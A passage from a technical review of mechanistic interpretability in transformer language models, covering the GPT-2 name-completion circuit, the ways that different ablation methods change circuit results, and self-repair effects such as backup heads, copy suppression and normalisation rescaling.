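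The MLPs are a larger gap in the explanation. Ablating every MLP after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads cannot complete the task alone. Heads were still a good starting point, because the task depends on moving names between positions and Wang and colleagues could test every head at each stage.

Researchers still use the circuit as a benchmark. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, builds its model of the task on the position and token signals. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks all 144 heads with a new method and treats the 26 heads from 2022 as the "ground truth". Given the incompleteness result, a method that ranks a head outside this set highly may have found something that Wang and colleagues missed.

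### Many directions in one head

The label "name mover" describes head 9.6's main effect on this task, but the head's output can vary in 64 dimensions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to split the matrices of GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs into perpendicular directions. They trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions on the name task. On their version of the task, the reduced model kept about 9% of the directions and made the same prediction as the full model 77% of the time. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model.

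In head 9.6, one important direction separated names from actions. In one prompt, "Jerry" and "Mary" had values near 2.8 along this direction, while "went" and "gave" were below −4. A second direction responded to names generally, and a third responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text. These descriptions rest mainly on activation patterns. Ahmad and colleagues note that they have not established each direction's causal role, and that the computation may not follow these axes.

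*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also looks inside the heads, by breaking up a model's weights. It criticises the 2022 circuit analysis for mapping the heads without explaining what their computations mean. It also traces how the output of previous-token head 4.11 feeds into induction head 5.5.

### One head with several tasks

A head may also do something different on other kinds of text. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten SAE features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two tasks. This estimate depends on human judgement and on the quality of the SAEs, so they checked one head by ablation. Head 10.2, a backup name mover, appeared to copy digits in text like "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and to help complete web addresses. Ablating it harmed performance on each task more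 than ablating any of the other eleven heads in its layer.

*Successor Heads* (2023) had already described a head that both continues ordered sequences, such as days of the week, and completes acronyms. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters. Forcing some heads to attend almost entirely to one chosen word improved translation across different languages and grammatical problems. This shows that a head can help with several tasks when its attention is changed, but an ablation would be stronger evidence that it normally performs them all.

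A head's role in one circuit therefore does not reliably predict what else ablating it will disrupt. For example, ablating head 10.2 to study name completion would also impair digit copying.

### One function across several heads

Several heads can also perform a single function together. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content. Their combined output is approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding words, which neurons in the same layer can use. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Colour" and "Labour" move its input in one direction, and "color" and "Texas" move it in the other. A researcher looking for a single "British spelling head" would miss this combined effect.

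In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of narrower heads called units here. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer. Each unit adds its output along a single direction, and only 64 are active per token. About a quarter of the units corresponded to functions shared by several original heads. One, which predicts "you" by induction, was divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

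They applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B and found units for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

Heads that appear to share a function sometimes behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, that looked redundant. Kissane and colleagues showed that 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens repeat, as in "A B C … A B", while 5.5 also responds when only one does. When they changed the first "A" to a random token, 5.1's average attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but 5.5's was still 0.43.

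### Larger models

The general kinds of head recur in other models more reliably than the exact circuit does. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports how many heads must be ablated in each of six models, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of the model's performance on a task. For the name task, the three Pythia models needed between two and five ablations, and the three Qwen2.5 models needed one each. The gap was wider for induction, where Pythia-1.4B needed 22 ablations and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed six. Size alone does not explain the difference between the families, because the largest model in each has about 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention,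 in which several heads share the same keys and values, but acknowledges that the families also differ in their training.

These counts do not show that one Qwen2.5 head performs the function of the whole 2022 circuit. Zeroing one shared set of values disrupts all six or seven heads that use it, so each ablation is a bigger change than in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was also in the first layer, where ablation may damage the model's basic processing of the words before it can compare names. Venkatesh's control for the name task, a head from the middle of the model, cannot rule this out. Zeroing is also a problem because later components may depend on a head's usual average output. Wang and colleagues used averages instead for this reason, after zeroing gave them noisy results.

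## How the choice of ablation changes the result

The score of 87% for the name-completion circuit depends on what Wang and colleagues substituted for the outputs of the heads they ablated. Later components always receive some vector from a head, even if that vector is all zeros. An ablation therefore compares the normal run with one that uses a substitute value, and different substitutes can give very different results.

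### Ways to replace an activation

Let A(x) be a unit's activation on prompt x.

| Method | What the researcher inserts | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the unit adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X)], the average over a set of reference prompts | How much depends on the way the unit differs from its average? |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), where x′ is a randomly drawn prompt | What happens if the unit responds to unrelated input? |
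| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with the relevant detail changed | How much depends on that detail? |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without information from the unit? |
| Noise corruption | e + ε in place of each key token's input vector e, with ε drawn from N(0, (3σ)²) | Which stored activations bring back the answer after the input is damaged? |

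Counterfactual ablation is activation patching with a closely matched prompt. Noise corruption damages the input instead of the unit, as in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which adds noise scaled to the standard deviation of the token vectors. Some studies combine methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced a unit's activation with its average over prompts that contain three different names.

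Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the optimal constant as

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X; A = a) is its prediction with the unit held at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The search for a* uses gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

### One head with three different effects

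Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Its average output would add 2, and its output from one randomly drawn prompt would subtract 1. If later components do not respond, the costs are

zero ablation: 3 − 0 = 3

mean ablation: 3 − 2 = 1

resample ablation: 3 − (−1) = 4

Each ablation measures a different effect, so none of these numbers is simply the head's importance. Of the 3 that the head contributes, 2 come from its average output and 1 is specific to this prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the specific part. Resampling removes both parts and adds a push towards "Rome". A different draw might contribute 5, and the ablation would then appear to improve the model by 2.

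Averaged over many draws, the effect of resampling would be 1, the same as for mean ablation, if the output depends linearly on the head. Li and Janson show that under linearity and a squared-error loss, the optimal constant is also the mean. Real models are not linear, so the methods give different results.

Mean ablation of a head that always adds 2 would change nothing, even if the model needed the head. Whether that is a mistake depends on the behaviour under study. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend zero ablation if the explanation of name completion should include how the model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

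### Two opposite errors

An ablation can hurt a model's performance by inserting misleading information as well as by removing the unit's information. Li and Janson call the first effect spoofing and the second deletion. Their example is a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the classifier does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input makes the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

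Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia 2.8B on prompts asking which of three sports an athlete plays. Accuracy was roughly 33%, the rate for random guessing, when they mean-ablated the whole model. It was 0% when they used resampling instead, because the inserted activations always came from an athlete in a different sport.

Spoofing can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training. If one head carries "Mary" while the others carry information about "John", later components may respond erratically to the conflict. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that zero ablation can even raise the right answer's logit by changing the final normalisation. An average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5.

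Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it creates a combination that the model has never seen. This is a problem only if later components treat the new value differently in a way that affects the output.

The opposite error is to leave in information that the ablation was meant to remove. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the reference prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Counterfactual prompts share most of their tokens with the original, so they may also preserve part of the answer. Less obviously, averaging separately at each token position can preserve information too. If only one prompt in the dataset has a twentieth token, the average at position 20 is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

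### Noise and matched prompts

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether causal tracing gives the same results without noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, similar to the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. They corrupted each prompt by either adding noise to the subject or replacing it with the other subject in the pair, then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

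The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with matched prompts. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. This weakens the evidence that factual recall is concentrated in the middle MLPs. However, matched prompts gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, so noise does not always exaggerate localisation.

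The number of layers restored together, called the window, also affects the result. With noise corruption, restoring five MLPs together had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend restoring single layers first, and using windows only if the separate effects are small.

They next tried to rediscover the name-completion heads in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which gives a normal prompt with the opposite answer. They then restored one head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measuring effects by the probability of the correct name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers with replacement. With noise, they detected two S-inhibition heads and no name movers,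 but also found a duplicate-token head that they had missed with replacement.

The name movers' attention may explain why noise gives different results. On normal prompts, they gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. After the replacement, they attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct. With noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered only 49% of the logit difference with noise, compared with 104% after the replacement. Noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as hiding the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend matched prompts wherever researchers can construct them.

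Even with matched prompts, researchers must choose which token to change. Replacing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every technique.

### Probability can hide negative units

The same experiments give different results when the measure changes. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability in the factual prompts with matched subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens. When they measured logit difference, it was only 1.22 times as large.

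Probability also cannot fall below zero. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the probability of the original correct name fell to 0.0005. Restoring a negative name mover, which lowers that name's logit, could hardly reduce the probability further, so neither of the negative name movers could be detected by measuring probability. The logit difference has no lower bound, so they could still be detected with it.

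Zhang and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, partly because it doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally. This is a disadvantage when studying the model's general preference for names. They consider KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distributions, a reasonable alternative for finding circuits.

### How circuit scores move

Miller and colleagues retested the name-completion circuit while varying the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated nodes or edges. A node is a component's whole output. An edge is the connection from one component to a later one, so ablating it changes only what that later component receives.

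Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the circuit's faithfulness substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit, also lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis specifies both edges and positions, so the closest test is to ablate every edge outside the circuit at each position. The median score in that test was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

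Averaging also affects faithfulness scores. Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations. It also depended on whether Miller and colleagues averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real prompts, calculating percentages first also gave higher scores, and the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

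Edge ablation can give a circuit a lower score than node ablation does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a token-copying task from five Pythia models. When they kept every outgoing edge of the selected components instead of only the selected edges, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. An unselected edge may help the behaviour or interfere with it, so either test can give the higher score.

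The ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resampling replaces it with identical information, so the edge is unnecessary. In earlier work, three automatic methods had appeared to fail on this model because researchers found circuits by resampling but compared them with the correct circuit under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

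### How much damage is avoidable

Li and Janson used optimal ablation to estimate how much of the damage from other ablation methods comes from spoofing. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the name task and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

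Optimal ablation is guaranteed to do somewhat less damage, because any replacement drawn independently of the prompt is a mixture of constants, and no constant does better than the best one. The size of the reduction shows that most of the damage from the other methods was avoidable, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than zero does. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

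The choice of ablation also affects how good a circuit appears. For name-completion circuits with 1,000 edges, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The 2022 circuit also compared better with alternatives under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the 2022 circuit's, whereas under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower.

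Li and Janson also applied the idea to causal tracing, replacing the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token then recovered at most 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7% with the constant. Tracing with the constant therefore separated the important layers from the others more sharply.

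The main objection to optimal ablation is that the fitted constants may help the model do the task in a different way. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely in complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The name task gives reason to doubt their argument, since its backup name movers mostly contribute when the usual ones are missing. A small drop in performance under optimal ablation therefore shows only that the model can do the task without a unit's information, not that it normally does.

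### Causal scrubbing

The methods so far test whether a unit matters. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests an explanation of what the unit does. If h(x) is the property that the unit supposedly represents, the researcher replaces

A(x) with A(x′), where h(x′) = h(x)

Miller and colleagues give the example of a unit that supposedly detects even numbers. Replacing its activation on 4 with its activation on 10 should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the unit must carry other information that the model uses, such as the number's size. The full method makes such replacements throughout the model, inside and outside the proposed circuit.

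Kissane and colleagues' test of the position signal had the same logic, since their altered prompts kept only the property that they thought mattered.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than a faithfulness score because a circuit with the right heads can still fail if the description of their roles is wrong. But a hypothesis can pass even if it describes finer distinctions than the model makes. If a unit detects only whether a number is even, the claim that it represents the remainder after division by 4 would pass, because numbers with the same remainder are all even or all odd.

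The full method is also limited by the computation it requires, because it treats every path from input to output separately. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and a path can pass through or skip each one, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, paths even if all the heads in a layer count as one component. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments and note that they are often impractical.

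### Which units are most sensitive to the method

Zero and mean ablation differ most for units whose average activation is far from zero. If a neuron's activation varies between 9 and 11 with an average of 10, zero ablation changes it by about 10 and mean ablation by at most 1. If it varies between −1 and 1 with an average of 0, the two methods have the same effect.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a 2025 study of grammar in seven models, supports this explanation. The study ablated the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical phenomenon and compared the losses in accuracy from zero and mean ablation. These losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Much of the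 research on ablation methods has used GPT-2, so zero and mean ablation may disagree less in many newer models than that research suggests.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zero-ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school maths problems by 40.6%, while mean-ablating them reduced it by 36.3%. Zero-ablating five random heads reduced it by 6.0%.

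Ablation methods that agree about a few important heads may still disagree about a whole circuit, because testing a circuit's faithfulness means ablating most of the model at once. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used zero ablation to check circuits in two Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the proposed circuit scored 64.0 when only it was left intact, while a comparison group of heads labelled "near-zero" scored 69.9. But removing the circuit had an effect of 16.0, compared with only 5.6 for the comparison group. According to the paper, a high faithfulness score under zero ablation may reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere.

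The ranking of methods for finding important units can change too. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when the researchers swapped activations between prompts did much worse under zero ablation. The versions of mean ablation tried in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, which is partly why the study used zero ablation. It treats the results as a test of complete removal and does not claim that zero is the right substitute in general.

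A unit's place in the model also affects the result. The first MLP in GPT-2 has a large effect whatever the task, as Zhang and Nanda note, because so much later computation builds on its output. Noise in the input also reaches early heads most directly, and it made head 0.10, which normally helps with name completion, appear to hurt performance.

Zero ablation is less artificial for dictionary features than for heads. Most features are zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero usually gives it a value it often takes, whereas mean ablation sets it to a small positive number that it may rarely take. Units that carry very specific information, such as a person's name, are difficult to ablate well with any method. Li and Janson acknowledge that such a unit may have no neutral constant.

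### What an ablation study needs to report

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation and add the output measure as a seventh. They compared seven well-known studies, and no two made the same six choices. Two of those studies, both described earlier, show how far apart the methods can be:

| Choice | Meng and colleagues' causal tracing | Wang and colleagues' circuit test |
|---|---|---|
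| Kind of unit | Layers | Attention heads |
| Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Stored activation from the normal run | Average over three-name prompts |
| Token positions | One at a time | All except those the circuit assigns to the head |
| Direction | Restore information in a damaged run | Remove information from a normal run |
| Units replaced | The units under test | Everything outside the circuit |
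| Output measure | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference |

Some of these choices follow from the hypothesis. If a circuit consists of particular edges at particular positions, Miller and colleagues recommend testing it at those edges and positions. For the other choices, often no single option is correct, so researchers have to state which one they used.

A paper should report more than the name of its ablation method. For mean ablation, it should say which prompts the average covers, how many there were, and whether the average was separate for each token position. For resampling or matched prompts, it should explain how the researchers chose the replacements and which tokens changed. These details matter even within one study, because the same procedure can remove different amounts of the relevant signal from different prompts, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and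 Sankarapu, 2026) shows.

Readers also need the scores of the intact and fully ablated models. On a task with two possible answers, a fully zeroed model may be right half the time, while a model with all its activations swapped may always give the other prompt's answer and score 0%. An accuracy of 50% would then mean no recovery in one study and considerable recovery in the other. Readers also need the spread across prompts and the order of averaging to interpret a result.

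Finally, a study should include a control of the same size as the ablated circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablated circuit with a random set containing the same number of heads and MLPs. It uses zero ablation for its main results and reports that its conclusions also hold with mean ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mean ablation as its main test and zero ablation as an additional one. Reporting both lets readers compare the results with studies that used only one.

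## Self-repair and redundancy after a part is removed

An ablation may have little effect because the model did not need the part, or because something else made up for its loss. The second possibility affects every ranking of units by ablation.

### Two parts that hide each other

Suppose heads A and B both detect that "Mary" is the right answer, and a later component adds 4 to the logit difference if it receives the signal from either head. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. Each head therefore appears to have no effect when tested alone, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. This is parallel redundancy, because both heads are active in the intact model.

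Suppose instead that A adds the 4 itself and B adds 4 only when A does not. The three ablations give the same results as before, but B is now a backup. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check what B does while A is working.

Rescaling can also offset the loss of a part, without a second part compensating. Before the model computes its logits, the final normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

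Joint ablation can detect that two parts cover for each other:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

In both examples with heads, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, whereas it would be 0 if the parts contributed independently. Testing every pair is practical only for coarse units. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and about 679 million pairs of MLP neurons.

### Backup name movers

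Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three known name movers at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads now affected the output directly. They called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers.

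The name describes only how these heads respond to an ablation. In the intact model, four of them behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the combined direct effect of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore partly active before the removal, which places them between the two idealised cases. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

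### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

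For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the top answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop would have equaled the direct effect if later layers did not respond, and would have been larger if they needed the ablated layer's output. In the examples shown, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which was named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

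In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between direct effect and compensation was closest to linear at attention layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation there came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the two responses are easy to confuse. Let a part contribute x, which normally equals u, and let the output be

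y = x + f

With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With a backup, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u otherwise, so y is always u. Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Under erasure, the part's contribution never reached the output, while under backup, the output depends on one of the two parts working.

### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair of individual heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They define

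self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablation reduces this to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has restored 0.3 of the missing 0.5. A negative score for a head with a positive direct effect indicates breakage, because later components now do worse.

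Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn over 1 million tokens of its training data. For many heads, later components compensated for the loss, but on average only partly. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens. The same head might get almost no repair on one token and more than its whole direct effect on another, in which case ablating it improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted how ablation would change the prediction.

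The definition covers only what a head adds directly to the output, so it is less informative about heads that work mainly by passing information to other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

### Copy suppression

One source of self-repair is a head that normally opposes the answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the behaviour of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, in three steps:

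1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. For "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token made the head attend to it more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text.

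In the name task, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the head subtracts less and the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads.

Backup name movers attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and they raise the logits of the names they attend to. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backups attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues expected this response to depend on the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary". Removing that part made little difference to most backups, so those backups must respond to something else in the output.

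When a head that suppresses tokens is removed, another head can make up for the lost suppression. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, the other negative head, 11.10, has less left to suppress. Ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more, so the measured effect of the ablation understates how strongly 10.7 suppresses the answer.

### Erasure neurons

Neurons can produce the same kind of repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too.

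Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, they ablated head 30.8 on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron out of the final layer's 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair usually had a negative direct effect. An analysis of whole layers would miss this, because the neuron's layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token.

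The neurons responsible for self-repair change from prompt to prompt. After one head in Pythia-160M was removed, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a final layer also made small changes that partly cancelled each other out, so the few strongest neurons do not account for the whole response.

### The normalisation factor

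Rescaling can repair even a head in the last layer, which has no later components to respond. Let S be the number that the final normalisation divides by in the normal run, and S′ the corresponding number after the ablation. If nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so self-repair is −0.31 − (−0.5) = 0.19. The 2% decrease in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss.

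The ratio tends to exceed 1 because the output of a head with a large direct effect often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough because it depends on capping each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Rescaling also changes logit differences less than individual logits. If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" has 10, multiplying both by 1.02 adds 0.28 to the logit of "Paris" but only 0.08 to the difference.

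### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on the name task exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

Self-repair is the difference between the direct effect that an ablation removes and the actual fall in the logit difference. It comes from reduced copy suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and the effect of normalisation. Ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97. Reduced copy suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

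They then compared six Pythia models after removing a similar direct effect from each. To see which responses mattered, they also froze the most responsive backup heads, or both these and the suppression heads, at their normal outputs. Three of the models illustrate the range:

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
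|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired the damage completely, while the largest repaired only about a third of it. One reason is that the suppression heads subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so reducing their suppression recovers less in the 12B model. The backups in the 12B model still offset some of the damage, since freezing them increases it by 0.30. But the 12B model has 34 heads among its most responsive backups, compared with nine in the 410M model, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over more heads may partly cancel each other out.

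### Compensation as a proportional response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair is a fixed response already present in the intact model. On this view, later parts always oppose the signal from an earlier part in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on when something breaks. An ablation reveals this opposition by changing the signal.

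In the study, four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Each model had a core of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the models' total preference for the right verdict by 53–57%.

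Instead of only deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength. If the core's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the average of the two activations and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The number λ is the dose. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's activation.

A standard ablation gives different doses on different prompts. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron twice as far past the midpoint of the two activations as the false statement does. For a pair with activations of 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. Mean ablation at a value of 4 is a dose of 0 for the first pair and −1 for the second. This might explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda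 found, although they studied ordinary text, which has no such natural pairs.

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much a later unit r supports the right verdict at each dose. They did this by replacing its activation with the value from the partner statement, also computed with the core dosed. Their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and γ is its response to the core's signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. For example, a counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −1 contributes −1 normally, 0 when the core is at the midpoint and +1 when the core's signal is reversed. It seems to come to the rescue, but it is only opposing the core throughout.

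The later units selected for testing have output weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1 fitted a line, whereas a switch would give a flat response up to some threshold. The line then predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Other smooth curves might fit too, and the response levelled off beyond −1.

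Three further tests support the view that the response is built in. Units whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73). The same responses appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked.

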